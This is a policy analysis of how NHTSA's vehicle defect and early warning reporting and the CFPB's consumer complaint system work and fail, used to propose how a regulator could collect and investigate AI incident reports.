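# What vehicle defect and consumer finance complaint systems teach about regulating AI incidents

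## Two kinds of complaint system

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates the safety of motor vehicles and their equipment in the United States. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) oversees banks, card issuers, debt collectors, credit reporting companies and other consumer finance firms. Both agencies invite and receive very large numbers of complaints, and both have legal powers over the companies that people complain about. Governments that want a similar channel for failures of artificial intelligence (AI) can learn from either, but the two agencies handle complaints quite differently. NHTSA pools complaints and searches them for faults that many vehicles share. The CFPB sends each complaint to the company for an answer and keeps the exchange as evidence about the market.

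### A car owner's complaint

NHTSA's authority comes from the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, as amended. Much of that authority depends on whether a vehicle has a safety defect, meaning a fault that creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in one. A manufacturer that has sold vehicles with a safety defect must recall them, which means it must notify the owners and provide a free remedy. NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) screens complaints and investigates possible defects.

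An owner of a 2009 Mazda 6 who finds heavy rust on the front sub-frame, near the steering rack, can file a complaint with NHTSA online, by phone or by post. According to a flowchart from the agency, staff review every complaint and post it on the agency's website. They may also ask the owner questions or pass the complaint on for technical analysis, where analysts estimate how severe the hazard is, how likely it is to occur and how many vehicles could have it. The agency may then open a formal investigation or keep monitoring the problem.

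This sequence does not commit NHTSA to act on any particular car. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* tells owners that the agency does not contact every complainant and that no set number of complaints opens an investigation. Owners can choose whether the manufacturer sees their details. An owner with a one-off fault should not expect the complaint to lead to a repair. But if the fault turns out to be a safety defect across the model, the recall covers every owner of an affected car, including those who never complained.

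The Mazda case went roughly that way. Complaints alleged that corrosion had broken steering or suspension attachments on 2009 and 2010 cars. ODI opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a formal investigation, and closed it because of a recall, according to *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2023). Few complaints have such a visible result. By the Inspector General's count, NHTSA received 75,267 complaints in 2019, 32,482 of them needed further substantive review, and ODI opened 88 investigations.

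ODI has the legal power to compel answers to its questions. Under the vehicle safety chapter of the U.S. Code, federal officers may copy a manufacturer's records, enter its factories, inspect a crashed vehicle and impound it for up to 72 hours. They may order anyone to answer specific questions under oath, and a court can punish a refusal as contempt. The same chapter is the legal basis for early warning reports, in which manufacturers must submit data on claims, repairs and complaints every quarter.

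Under a further section of the U.S. Code, once the government has heard the manufacturer's side and decided that a safety defect exists, it must order the manufacturer to notify owners and fix the defect. The manufacturer must also do this without an order if it learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that the defect is related to safety. That wording leaves the first judgement to the party that would pay for the recall, so the agency needs evidence that does not depend on the manufacturer's opinion, such as complaints.

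### A bank customer's complaint

Congress created the CFPB in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, in response to the 2008 financial crisis. WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) describes the agency's purpose as protecting consumers from deceptive or unfair practices. CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) lists collecting, investigating and responding to complaints among the agency's primary functions under the act.

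A customer whose bank has charged a fee and will not refund it can complain through the CFPB's online form. The customer selects the bank from a list, describes the problem and attaches statements or letters. According to the CFPB's *Submit a complaint about a financial product or service*, the agency then forwards the complaint to the bank, or to another government agency that could help more. The bank generally replies within 15 days, and the customer can then comment on the reply. In 2025 the CFPB received more than 6.6 million complaints and sent about 6 million of them to companies, nearly all within a day.

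The bank has to answer a complaint but does not have to grant what the customer asks for. Companies can close a complaint with money, with some other relief such as a corrected record, or with an explanation alone. CFPB figures show that in 2025, 10% of complaints about checking and savings accounts ended in money, 5% in other relief and 83% in an explanation. Companies choose the category themselves, and the agency's reviewers found that their most common mistake is to record only an explanation when the customer also got relief, so the true share with relief may be a little higher. Manatt's *CFPB Updates Complaint Portal and Seeks Public Input on Intake Process*, a law firm's note on changes to the online form, describes new screens that remind customers that the agency does not guarantee an investigation or a resolution.

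The statute behind the duty to answer covers only some of the companies that receive complaints. The U.S. Code's *Response to consumer complaints and inquiries* section requires a timely response from companies that the CFPB supervises under a provision covering the largest banks, savings associations and credit unions. The CFPB sent complaints to more than 4,000 companies in 2025, far more than that provision covers. The same section gives customers a right to information about their own accounts, but a company may withhold confidential commercial information, including the algorithm behind a credit score. Someone who suspects that a scoring system has misjudged them can therefore demand an answer, but the company does not have to disclose how the system works.

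Complaints remain useful after the exchange between customer and company. The CFPB shares them with state and federal agencies for supervision, enforcement and market monitoring. Reporters have used them too. In *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers*, Jacobs (2026) describes repeatedly drawing on them for investigative stories. That was before the CFPB announced in August 2026 that it would stop publishing narratives, in which complainants describe what happened in their own words.

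Besides handling complaints, the CFPB has the power under Dodd-Frank to examine the companies it supervises, demand documents and testimony, and bring cases for refunds and penalties. Lately it has used those powers much less. In December 2026 Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed the agency's new priorities. Its report, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, found that the CFPB had closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and had started one enforcement case under those priorities. In earlier years it had started between 8 and 56. The CFPB still forwarded complaints, which suggests that individual complaints can be resolved even when a regulator does little enforcement. But finding patterns across complaints helps people only if officials act on them.

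### Five steps, and three ways of finding out

For all their differences, both systems run through the same five steps: event, report, screening, investigation and remedy.

| Step | NHTSA | CFPB |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A fault appears in a vehicle, with or without a crash | A customer has a problem with a financial company |
| Report | The owner files a complaint | The customer files a complaint that names the company |
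| Screening | Staff review the complaint and look for others like it | Staff check that the complaint is complete and route it |
| Investigation | ODI works out whether a safety defect exists across a group of vehicles | The company looks into the case; the CFPB may separately examine the company |
| Remedy | A recall covers every affected vehicle | The company offers money, a correction or only an explanation; an enforcement case can cover many customers |

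The investigation row matters most for anyone copying these systems. At the CFPB, the company under complaint investigates first, which is why the agency can handle millions of complaints a year. ODI does its own investigating and handles a few dozen investigations. Steps can also be skipped. Manufacturers often recalled vehicles before a formal investigation began, so NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls in 2019, many times the number of investigations it opened.

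In both systems, members of the public file complaints voluntarily, so a complaint exists only if someone noticed a problem, blamed the product and took the trouble to write. Mandatory reports, such as early warning reports, come from companies that must file them by law or order, and they can cover events whose victims never contacted the government. But the company decides how to classify what it knows, and there may be things it does not know. The early warning statute bars NHTSA from demanding records that a manufacturer does not possess.

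Inspectors can find problems that nobody has reported. NHTSA buys vehicles and equipment from dealers and retailers and tests them against federal safety standards, and a failed test can lead to an investigation. CFPB examiners similarly check a company's books. But inspectors see only what they choose to look at, and no test programme would cover rust on a nine-year-old sub-frame unless somebody had already thought of that problem.

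### What an AI channel would add

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or failure causes or contributes to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. It also separates incidents from flaws, and the vehicle system shows why that is useful. Rust on a sub-frame is a flaw, while the loss of steering is an event. ODI collects reports of both, but it ultimately has to establish the flaw, because that is what a recall can fix.

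Several collections of AI incidents already exist. The OECD runs a monitor that searches the web for news stories about them. The AI Incident Database and similar projects take submissions from volunteers, then filter and publish them. These sources catch striking cases, such as a $25.6 million AI-assisted scam. They are much less likely to catch a chatbot that gives thousands of people the same slightly wrong advice about a medicine, since no single case would make the news. Wei and Heim add that such databases often lack the details needed to learn from an incident and have little support from industry or government.

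AI developers publish some information themselves, but least about what happens after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 index that scored developers on how much they disclose. The average score was 47% for information about risks and 15% for downstream impact, the lowest of any area. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a government system that takes reports from both developers and users, partly to narrow the gap between what companies and officials know.

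A regulator-run channel could go further than either source because the regulator could investigate the reports it receives. A database curator who receives ten similar submissions can publish them, but ODI can respond to ten similar complaints by demanding the manufacturer's records and questioning its engineers under oath. An AI channel would have this advantage only if the law gave the regulator comparable powers.

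A serious objection to putting a regulator in charge is that people will not volunteer their own mistakes to an agency that can fine them. Wei and Heim point out that, for this reason, a system built for learning and a system built for holding companies to account tend to need opposite designs, and they suggest keeping the two separate. The objection is strongest when the reporter is also the party at fault, such as a pilot or a software engineer. It is much weaker for complaints from the public, since a car owner has no reason to fear a penalty on the manufacturer. Wei and Heim drew their lessons from nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides, but not road vehicles or consumer finance. The systems in those two industries rely most on ordinary complainants, so they are a useful addition.

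### Where AI differs from cars and loans

AI systems change more often than cars. ODI can pool complaints about a 2009 Mazda 6 because the car is much the same in Ohio as in Texas, and much the same in 2018 as when it left the factory. A chatbot's developer can change the model, its instructions or its safety filters overnight under the same product name, so two complaints made a month apart may concern different systems. NHTSA aims to finish a preliminary evaluation within eight months and an engineering analysis, the more thorough second stage, within 18 months. A developer may replace a model more than once in that time. Modern cars also receive software updates, so the difference is one of degree, but a report about an AI system needs a date and, if possible, a version to be of much use.

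Cars and AI systems also differ in the evidence a regulator can collect. A regulator can buy a car, take it apart and count how many the manufacturer built. Without that count, fifty complaints could mean a dangerous car or merely a popular one. When an AI system runs on the developer's own servers, the developer holds both the usage figures and the logs of what the system did. Finance is a closer parallel, since a bank also holds the records of a disputed transaction, although its customer at least gets a statement. Evidence is even harder to get for models that anyone can download. Bommasani and colleagues note that the developers of these models may be poorly placed to track how people use them, and suggest collecting figures from the companies that host the models instead. A reporting duty limited to records the developer holds, like the one in the early warning statute, would produce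 very little in such cases.

People affected by an AI incident may not know that AI was involved, and of all the differences from car and consumer finance complaints, this one does the most damage to a complaint system. The owner of a rusting car knows the car is the problem. CFPB staff define a complaint as one about "an identifiable entity" and the consumer's own experience of a product, and a bank customer can usually meet both conditions. A job applicant rejected by a screening tool may know only that no interview came, and the target of a cloned voice may believe throughout that the caller was a relative, so neither would think of filing an AI complaint.

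Other people may know more. The deployer (the organisation using the AI system) knows that AI is involved, and a doctor or fraud investigator may see the same odd result in several cases. Wei and Heim cite a somewhat encouraging study from aviation, which estimated that the US aviation regulator's reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. One central system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added detail to another 7% that had also come from other sources.

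## What manufacturers must report

A car owner can describe what went wrong with one car, but the manufacturer hears from thousands of owners, pays for warranty repairs, answers lawsuits and sends engineers to examine wrecks. Before 2000, it could keep most of that information to itself unless NHTSA asked for it. Congress changed the law after a series of fatal crashes involving Firestone tyres.

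### Firestone and the TREAD Act

The tread on certain Firestone tyres could peel away at speed. Many of the vehicles that crashed as a result were Ford Explorers, which tended to roll over. Several organisations had some of the evidence well before NHTSA acted. In July 1998 a researcher at the insurer State Farm sent the agency details of 21 tread failures. In 1999 Ford began replacing the tyres on vehicles in Saudi Arabia, but no US law required it to tell NHTSA. The agency opened an investigation in May 2000, and Firestone announced a recall of about 6.5 million tyres that August.

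At hearings in September 2000, Congress asked why NHTSA, Firestone and Ford had not found the problem sooner. According to the Department of Transportation (DOT) Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Office of Defects Investigation* (2002), Congress concluded that NHTSA had too little data about the tyres and had missed the trend in the data it did have. The lack of data was easier to fix by law. In October 2000 Congress passed the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act, which ordered NHTSA to write a rule on early warning reports. Companies now also have to report safety campaigns that they run abroad, so Ford could no longer replace tyres overseas without telling NHTSA.

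The DOT Office of Inspector General pointed out in 2002 that the act did not require reports from insurers, safety groups or the lawyers who sue manufacturers, all of whom might know about a defect. A warning like State Farm's would still be voluntary. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2025) summarises a comment from an insurers' trade association, which was still suggesting that the agency ask insurers how to improve the reports.

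### What companies send

Only larger manufacturers file the full set of reports. The threshold is 5,000 vehicles a year for cars, trucks, motorcycles and trailers, and 100 for buses, according to NHTSA's *Proposed Improvements to Early Warning Reporting Data* (2023). Smaller companies have to report an incident only when they receive a claim or notice of a death.

Much of each quarterly report consists of counts of property damage claims, consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports for every make and model, going back nine model years. A field report is a written account of a failure that reaches the manufacturer from its own staff, a dealer or a fleet owner. The manufacturer breaks down each count by codes such as steering, seats or fire. If a manufacturer reports 300 warranty claims under "electrical system" for one model, the claims could be for dead radios or smoking dashboards,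 and NHTSA would have to ask for the manufacturer's records to find out which.

Manufacturers report claims and notices about deaths and injuries individually. Each entry gives the vehicle, the date and place, the number of people hurt and the parts the claimant blames, but has no field for what allegedly went wrong with those parts. NHTSA therefore writes back to ask for police reports, data from the car's crash recorder and the manufacturer's own assessment. In 2021 it did so for every fatal incident and 18% of the non-fatal ones.

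A manufacturer's duty to report starts when it receives a claim or notice alleging that a defect caused the harm, regardless of when the crash happened. The entry is due within 60 days of the end of the quarter in which the claim or notice arrived. If a family sues two years after a crash, NHTSA may not receive the early warning report about it until more than two years after it happened.

Manufacturers must also send copies of non-dealer field reports, which generally come from their own technical staff. NHTSA received about 106,000 a year between 2021 and 2023. ODI staff regard them as the most important early warning data because they can give a technical basis for opening an investigation. But their quality varies widely. One manufacturer sent a few lines restating the customer's complaint, while another sent the technician's analysis, the root cause and whether the repair had worked.

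Manufacturers must also give NHTSA their service bulletins, which are instructions to dealers about known faults, even when the fault is unrelated to safety. They must report a foreign recall within five working days if they sell a substantially similar vehicle in the United States.

Under Part 573 of the federal vehicle regulations, manufacturers also have five working days to tell NHTSA about a known safety defect. The five days start when the manufacturer determines that the defect is related to safety, so delaying that decision delays the deadline. NHTSA can penalise a manufacturer for deciding too late, but it then has to show what the manufacturer knew and when.

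| Item | What NHTSA receives, and when | Traceable to an incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage claims, complaints, warranty claims, field reports | Counts by model and code, every quarter | Only if NHTSA asks for the records |
| Death and injury claims | An entry for each incident, every quarter | Yes |
| Non-dealer field reports | Copies, every quarter | Yes |
| Service bulletins and similar notices | Copies, every month | No, but they describe a fault |
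| Foreign recalls | A report within five working days | No, but they identify a product and a fault |
| Known safety defect | A report within five working days of the company's decision | No, but it identifies the defect and the vehicles |

After two decades of these reports, NHTSA concluded that the counts of complaints and field reports were the least effective part and were burdensome to produce. The items it rated most highly included individual claims, copies of field reports, bulletins and foreign recalls. Anyone designing a similar duty for another industry should give this conclusion considerable weight, because NHTSA itself had asked for the counts.

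### Miscoding

The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) gives the fullest account of how the system worked in practice. Manufacturers then sorted faults into 24 codes, although ODI estimated that an average vehicle may have over 15,000 components. ODI staff said, for example, that a company could report a faulty air bag part inside a seat under air bags, seats or the electrical system. An older version of the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations requires a company to count an item under every code it involves, but the company still has to judge which codes apply. ODI analysts made a practice of not helping manufacturers that asked. Staff believed that further guidance would need a new rule.

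Some of the miscoding appears deliberate. ODI staff told the auditors that some manufacturers wrote phrases such as "strange odor" in field reports to avoid categorising an incident as a fire. A search for fires would miss those cases. Inconsistent categories also affected the data on General Motors' faulty ignition switches. ODI's investigative chiefs told the auditors that the counts were of little use.

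In 2012, Alice and Randy Whitfield, researchers who had successfully sued NHTSA for access to the data, proposed a remedy. The Safety Record's *Inspector Agrees with SRS* (2015), a post on a vehicle safety consultancy's blog, quotes their suggestion that death and injury claims carry one code for the part and a linked code for the type of failure. An entry could then read "seat wiring, overheated" instead of "seats". NHTSA's 2023 study lists a similar idea, a standard classification of hazards, as a subject for further work.

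NHTSA rarely made the checks that might have caught some of this. Officials told the auditors that they had never used their inspection power to check the records behind early warning reports, and ODI's director described the arrangement as an "honor system". ODI also asked manufacturers for the documents behind the numbers less often, from an average of 23 times a year in 2006 to 2009 to four times a year in 2010 to 2014. Staff attributed the drop to their workload. These findings are more than a decade old, and by October 2024 NHTSA and the auditors had closed all the audit's recommendations.

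### Missing reports and the penalties for them

The same audit describes an unnamed manufacturer that failed to report about 1,700 death and injury claims. The details match Honda. When it announced the Honda settlement, the Department of Transportation put the number of unreported incidents at 1,729. Honda had reported 1,114 over the same period, according to the Americus Times-Recorder's *U.S. regulators hit Honda with record fine of $70 million*, so NHTSA had received reports of about two in every five incidents.

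The causes were mostly mundane. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* of December 2014, Honda had not entered the date it received some claims in a database, so the reporting system skipped them. The system missed others because of coding problems in the software. Honda had also interpreted "notice" to exclude certain documents from third parties.

Honda's response to the gap is harder to excuse. According to the Daily Herald's *Honda fined $70 million for not reporting death, injury complaints*, the company admitted that it learned of the omissions in 2011 and took no action for three years. In late 2011 or early 2012, two employees of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation called Honda about inconsistencies in its reports, but they never got a full explanation and the office did not pursue the matter. NHTSA took enforcement action only after Honda reported the omissions itself in October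 2014.

Honda paid $70 million in penalties. NHTSA charged it with two related series of violations, one for failing to report deaths and injuries and one for failing to report warranty claims and similar data, and Congress had capped the penalty at the time at $35 million per series. Honda also had to write down its reporting procedures, train staff every year and pay for two outside audits with public results. It had 30 days to identify any incident missing from its reports in which an air bag inflator had ruptured, because NHTSA was already investigating those inflators.

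The audit's other case is a maker of recreational vehicles that filed no early warning data for over ten years. ODI discovered this in November 2004 but did nothing about it until September 2014. The company appears to be Forest River, since NHTSA's letter to Forest River, *Failure to Fully Respond to Special Order* (2014), concerns apparent violations of the same duty in the same months. The Safety Record's *NHTSA Fines Bus Maker Forest River* traces the government's interest to lawsuits over a fatal bus crash in 2009. If so, the victims' lawyers prompted scrutiny that an audit should have prompted. NHTSA fined Forest River $35 million, but collected $5 million in cash and made the rest depend on the company's later conduct.

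Fiat Chrysler's penalty followed in December 2015. Its reporting software had failed to recognise reportable deaths and injuries, and nobody had updated it to include the Fiat brand when Fiat cars went on sale in the United States in 2011, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fiat Chrysler to pay $70 million fine to U.S. government* (2015). AutoInformed's *US DOT Fines Fiat Chrysler $70 Million more* lists Ferrari, Triumph and Spartan among the other companies that NHTSA had recently penalised over early warning reports. So many cases so close together suggest that companies had often left out required information and that NHTSA had only just begun to look for it.

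NHTSA's *Civil Penalty Settlements* lists a later case, a $130 million penalty against Volvo Group, a truck maker, in January 2023 for violations that included unreported deaths and injuries. The sum collected can be far less than the sum announced. The same page shows that Diono, a child seat company, agreed to a $500,000 penalty for a late recall and reporting failures, and paid $120,000 of it in instalments of $10,000.

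The maximum penalty is now higher. The Code of Federal Regulations sets it at $27,874 per violation per day, up to $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. One unreported incident would take nearly 14 years to reach that cap. If each of Honda's 1,729 omissions counted as a separate violation within one series, the company would reach it in three days. Counted this way, the more incidents a company omits, the sooner further delay stops increasing its penalty.

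In 2024 a member of the public, Eric Hein, searched NHTSA's online early warning data for a trailer manufacturer and could not find it. The agency confirmed that the company had missed several quarterly reports. Hein also alleged that trailer makers had failed to report seven fatal crashes, but NHTSA found that at most one should have been reported. Four of the trailers were too old for the rule to apply, so a manufacturer could comply fully without telling the agency about those deaths.

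### What whistleblowers add

An employee can reveal that a company's engineers knew about a defect for months before its managers made a decision, which coded reports cannot show. NHTSA may pay a whistleblower up to 30% of the money it collects when their information contributes significantly to a case with penalties above $1 million.

NHTSA made its first whistleblower award in 2021, paying an informant more than $24 million for information about Hyundai and Kia. The companies had been late in recalling over 1.6 million vehicles and had given the agency inaccurate information about serious engine defects. Their penalties totalled $210 million, of which they paid $81 million in cash, and NHTSA awarded the informant the maximum 30% of that cash. Because the award depends on the money collected, an agency that suspends most of a penalty also reduces the informant's award.

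NHTSA completed the rules for its whistleblower programme in December 2024. It says current and former employees and contractors of manufacturers, suppliers and dealerships can qualify. One large award is weak evidence of how often insiders will come forward, but the case exposed late recalls, which are hard to detect when the deadline depends on the company's own decision.

### Burden and confidentiality

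NHTSA estimates that its reporting rules on potential defects require 51,327 hours of work and cost the industry about $2.8 million a year. That averages roughly $10,000 for each of the 273 manufacturers. Two-thirds of the hours are spent maintaining computer systems. The estimate assumes quick work, such as five minutes to process a field report, but even several times the cost would be small for a large carmaker.

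The industry's main objection is to 24 possible improvements that NHTSA identified in 2023. Companies would send individual records of property damage claims and dealer field reports instead of counts, file many items monthly and cover vehicles up to 15 years old. They would also send a list of their internal safety evaluations every two months. Auto Innovators, the carmakers' trade association, objected that NHTSA had not estimated the cost of any of these changes. It expected companies to need more staff, new software and much more legal review, and it thought that dropping the complaint counts would save little because companies had built the systems for reporting them years ago.

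The association has a stronger argument about internal evaluations. A safety concern may begin with a bad batch from a supplier or an odd result in a factory check, and an engineer may dismiss it at once. It is hard to write a rule that defines when such a concern becomes an evaluation. Carmakers made the same point in 2001 and added that a duty to report investigations might discourage companies from starting them. NHTSA dropped the idea at the time.

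NHTSA calculated that, even with its other improvements, its analysis of incidents without a claim would draw on less than 10% of the data available to manufacturers that might give the earliest or strongest signs of a defect. The TREAD Act forbids reporting requirements that unduly burden manufacturers, and it requires NHTSA to consider both the cost of reporting and whether the agency can make meaningful use of the reports. Individual records of serious events do well on that test, unlike bare counts, so there is a good case for requiring more detail where harm is severe. In February 2025, however, NHTSA was seeking to renew the existing requirements without change.

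NHTSA's *Compendium for Motor Vehicles having an Annual Production of 500 or more* lists which of manufacturers' data the agency automatically treats as confidential, including warranty claims, consumer complaints and field reports. Carmakers have a commercial reason to want this, since a rival could learn from warranty data which parts fail and how often. But it also means outsiders cannot check the field reports, where ODI staff found "strange odor". Hein could notice the missing trailer maker only because part of the database is public.

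### Writing the duty for AI developers

An AI developer's equivalent of a warranty file is a mix of user complaints, legal claims, reports from business customers and logs of what the system did. A reporting law would have to specify which records developers must keep, because nobody can audit deleted conversations. For each reported incident, the developer should keep the relevant logs, the date it learned of the event, and the exact model version, instructions and safety filters in use at the time. NHTSA makes manufacturers keep the records behind their early warning reports for five years, which is a reasonable period for AI incident files too. Keeping every conversation that long would intrude badly on users' privacy, so the five-year period should apply only where there is a complaint, a claim or an internal finding of harm.

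Developers need to use the same product and version names in their usage figures and incident reports. NHTSA has trouble calculating failure rates for some vehicles because the product names in production figures differ from those in the failure data. A regulator would have the same problem if an AI developer reported usage by product and incidents by model version. Developers should also report their fixes. Carmakers disagree about whether they must tell NHTSA about software updates that correct faults, because the rule was written before such updates became common. For an AI system, a change to a safety filter may be the only outward sign that the company found a problem.

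If developers had to report only after a claim blamed their product, they would report few AI incidents, because many victims will not know that AI was involved. The duty should also begin when a deployer reports a harm or the developer's own staff identify one. The carmakers' objection about internal evaluations applies here too, so the law should tie the duty to an event whose date an outsider can establish. This could be a decision to withdraw or alter a model for safety reasons, or the opening of an incident file above a set level of severity.

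Developers should report serious harms individually. They could not send every complaint about a popular chatbot, but a random sample of complete records would be more useful than a total count. The coding guide should include codes for what the system was doing and how it failed. "Medical advice, invented dose" gives an investigator somewhere to start, whereas "inaccurate output" would be as vague as "strange odor" in a vehicle complaint. The guide also needs worked examples of borderline cases, and the regulator should publish its answers to companies' questions about codes.

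The regulator should audit on a fixed schedule, even when it suspects nothing. An auditor could sample lawsuits and public complaints and check whether the company reported the same events. The auditor should also test the reporting software and check that it covers every current product, because many of the vehicle omissions began with a coding error or a forgotten brand. A company with nothing to report should have to file a signed statement saying so. Under that rule, Forest River would have had to file about forty false statements or miss about forty deadlines to go ten years without reporting, and a simple reminder system could have flagged the missed deadlines.

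The penalty for leaving events out of a report should keep growing with the number omitted, and a cap tied to revenue would allow this better than a fixed cap. A company that finds its own mistake should pay much less if it reports the mistake within weeks, but it should lose that discount if it waits three years, as Honda did. Employees who reveal an omission should receive a share of the full penalty, including any part the regulator suspends.

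## From complaints to a decision to investigate

In 2015 half of ODI's advanced screeners told auditors they relied less on early warning reports because the reports arrived so late. ODI relied mainly on complaints from the public to spot defects. To open an investigation, its staff have to notice that several complaints describe the same fault and then judge it dangerous enough to pursue. Two audits, eight years apart, found weaknesses at both stages.

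### What complainants get wrong

In 2015 ODI's online form asked owners to choose up to three affected parts from a list of 18. The list included terms such as "adaptive equipment" and defined none of them. The employee who read every incoming complaint told the DOT Office of Inspector General that 50 to 75% of complaints named the wrong part. He said about 25% lacked the detail needed to tell whether there was a safety problem. These are one person's estimates, but they are plausible, because a driver whose engine dies on a motorway probably doesn't know whether the fuel pump or the ignition failed.

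Missing details can make a serious complaint useless. In 2005, one owner reported that the air bags had not inflated in a crash that destroyed the car and injured someone, but did not say which side of the car was hit. Air bags are not meant to inflate in every crash, so ODI could not tell whether these had failed. Owners also could not attach photographs or police reports to the complaint form, although the Consumer Product Safety Commission's form accepted up to 25 files.

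The agency's contractors also made mistakes. In 2003 a driver reported that the engine had cut out three times after a knee knocked the keys. Although the driver's description was clear, the contractors filed the complaint under headlight switches, so a search for ignition faults would have missed it.

Part codes work even less well for software. *A Check Engine Light for the Automotive Industry*, by Jones, Kempegowda and colleagues, searched about two million NHTSA complaints for unusual clusters. It found that clusters filed under "Other or Unknown" rose sharply from about 2015. Most of these involved faults that spread across sensors, displays and electronic modules, so the faults belonged to no single part.

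In nearly every AI complaint, the person complaining would not know which part of the system caused the problem. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice, for example, cannot know whether the model, its instructions or a connected search tool was at fault. A complaint form should therefore ask what the person was using the system for, what the system did, what harm followed and when, but not which part failed. It should also let the person attach a copy of the exchange. Staff or software can categorize the complaint afterwards and change the category if more information arrives.

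### One reader for 330 complaints a day

ODI received nearly 78,000 complaints in 2014, or about 330 each working day. A single employee decided which ones deserved a closer look, and he spent roughly half his day on other work. That left him about 44 seconds per complaint if he took no breaks. He passed about 10% to eight advanced screeners, or around four a day each. The DOT Office of Inspector General found no assurance that anyone looked at the other 90% again.

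The first reader had no formal guidance. He forwarded most complaints about seat belts or about air bags that had failed to deploy, and he favoured failures that gave the driver little warning. He gave lower priority to engines, transmissions and bodywork. He also held back complaints that he believed an existing recall covered, which was risky because such a complaint may be the first sign that the repair does not work or that the recall missed some affected vehicles.

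The advanced screeners could have caught some of his mistakes, since they had access to every complaint and their managers encouraged them to search for similar ones. Four of the eight said they did not search consistently, in some cases because it took too long. From 2013, ODI also required them to record why they had dropped a complaint. In the last quarter of that year, they gave no reason for about 57% of the complaints they dropped. If one of those cars later turned out to be dangerous, nobody could tell whether the screener had misunderstood the complaint or had barely read it.

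Other regulators have similar staffing. Three or four technicians at China's product quality regulator review more than 40,000 vehicle complaints a year, according to interviews with its officials in *Screening Consumer Complaints for Recall Management* (Shi, Qu and Liu, 2024).

NHTSA no longer relies on one reader. According to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), complaints go to the ODI division responsible for the vehicle's manufacturer, where staff read them daily. Specialists read complaints about tyres and child seats. The agency's figures for 2019 imply that about 43% of complaints raised issues needing further review, far more than the 10% that the single reader passed on, although the two figures may not describe quite the same step.

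Dividing the work by manufacturer also makes it easier to miss defects in shared parts. If several carmakers buy the same faulty part, the complaints about it go to several teams, and each team may see too few to worry about. Before 2016 ODI divided its work by vehicle system, which made shared parts easier to spot but scattered the complaints about any one manufacturer. An AI regulator would often face the problem of shared parts, because many deployers build products on the same developer's model. It would need to record both the product and the underlying model for each complaint, and be able to search by either.

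### How much evidence ODI wanted

When the auditors asked in 2015 what it took to propose an investigation, the chief of ODI's screening division named three factors: the complaint rate (relevant complaints divided by vehicles produced), the severity of the possible harm, and an identified part or root cause.

The screening chief's colleagues did not agree that a proposal needed to show severity, frequency and root cause. NHTSA's lawyers said the agency must always show severity, but could then force a recall by establishing either frequency or root cause. ODI's director did not think a root cause was necessary and wanted screeners to focus on the safety consequences. Two investigation chiefs agreed that a pattern of safety problems mattered more than its cause. The screening chief still expected his staff to find the root cause, because he thought it made a proposal compelling.

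His approach had some logic, because ODI had only 16 investigators and a case that starts with a known cause should take less of their time. But the best evidence about a cause is usually in the manufacturer's files, and ODI generally did not demand those files until it opened an investigation. The lawyers believed that ODI could compel information earlier, but three of the eight screeners did not know that.

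Screeners therefore tried to find causes themselves, often without suitable training. One froze a brake component to see how ice would affect it. Another checked a vehicle for exhaust fumes and smelled nothing, but investigators later measured enough carbon monoxide in it to cause headache, fatigue and nausea.

A regulator should ask for less evidence to open an investigation than to order a remedy. To open one, it needs a credible account of serious harm or a complaint rate that chance does not easily explain. It need not know the cause first, since finding the cause is part of the investigation's purpose. This matters even more with AI, because outsiders can seldom inspect a model and even its developer may struggle to explain a particular output.

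### The proposals ODI turned down

Screeners proposed 56 investigations of light vehicles in 2013, and ODI declined 32 of them. It recorded no justification for 18 of those refusals. ODI also recorded no reason for its 2007 decision not to investigate air bag failures in General Motors cars.

A large number of complaints did not guarantee an investigation. In June 2013 a screener proposed investigating headlamps that went out on 2003 to 2005 vehicles, citing about 400 complaints. ODI declined, partly because officials doubted that an investigation would lead to a recall. A year later another screener proposed investigating a sudden loss of power steering in 2007 to 2011 vehicles. Complaints about that problem had passed 1,000 by November 2014. The director rejected the proposal after deciding that the hazard was minimal. The manufacturer had extended its warranty to cover the fault, but ODI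 did not check whether this dealt with the problem adequately. The director also rejected a proposal, based on just over 46 complaints, to investigate a 2012 model that intermittently lost electrical power.

The DOT Office of Inspector General does not report how many of each vehicle were on the road, so these totals don't show whether the refusals were wrong. The refusals are troubling mainly because ODI had no agreed test for judging proposals.

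ODI officials preferred cases that were likely to end in a recall, and about 70% of the investigations from 2011 and 2012 ended in one. One chief of investigation worried that opening many cases without a recall would damage ODI's credibility with manufacturers. The preference makes some sense, since an investigation takes up scarce staff and can harm a company that has done nothing wrong. But the chance of a recall is a poor guide to priority on its own. An investigation with a 30% chance of revealing a defect that kills people may well be worth more than one with a 90% chance of revealing a minor hazard.

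Past refusals also discouraged new proposals. In 2012 a screener proposed investigating rusty sub-frames on vehicles from 2002 and 2003 because corrosion had allegedly caused wheels to collapse. ODI officials objected to the age of the vehicles, and afterwards staff hesitated to raise similar problems in older cars. Yet the Mazdas recalled in 2018 for the same fault were eight or nine years old. Another screener knew of a hood that could fly open while the car was moving, but did not propose an investigation because earlier proposals about hood latches had failed.

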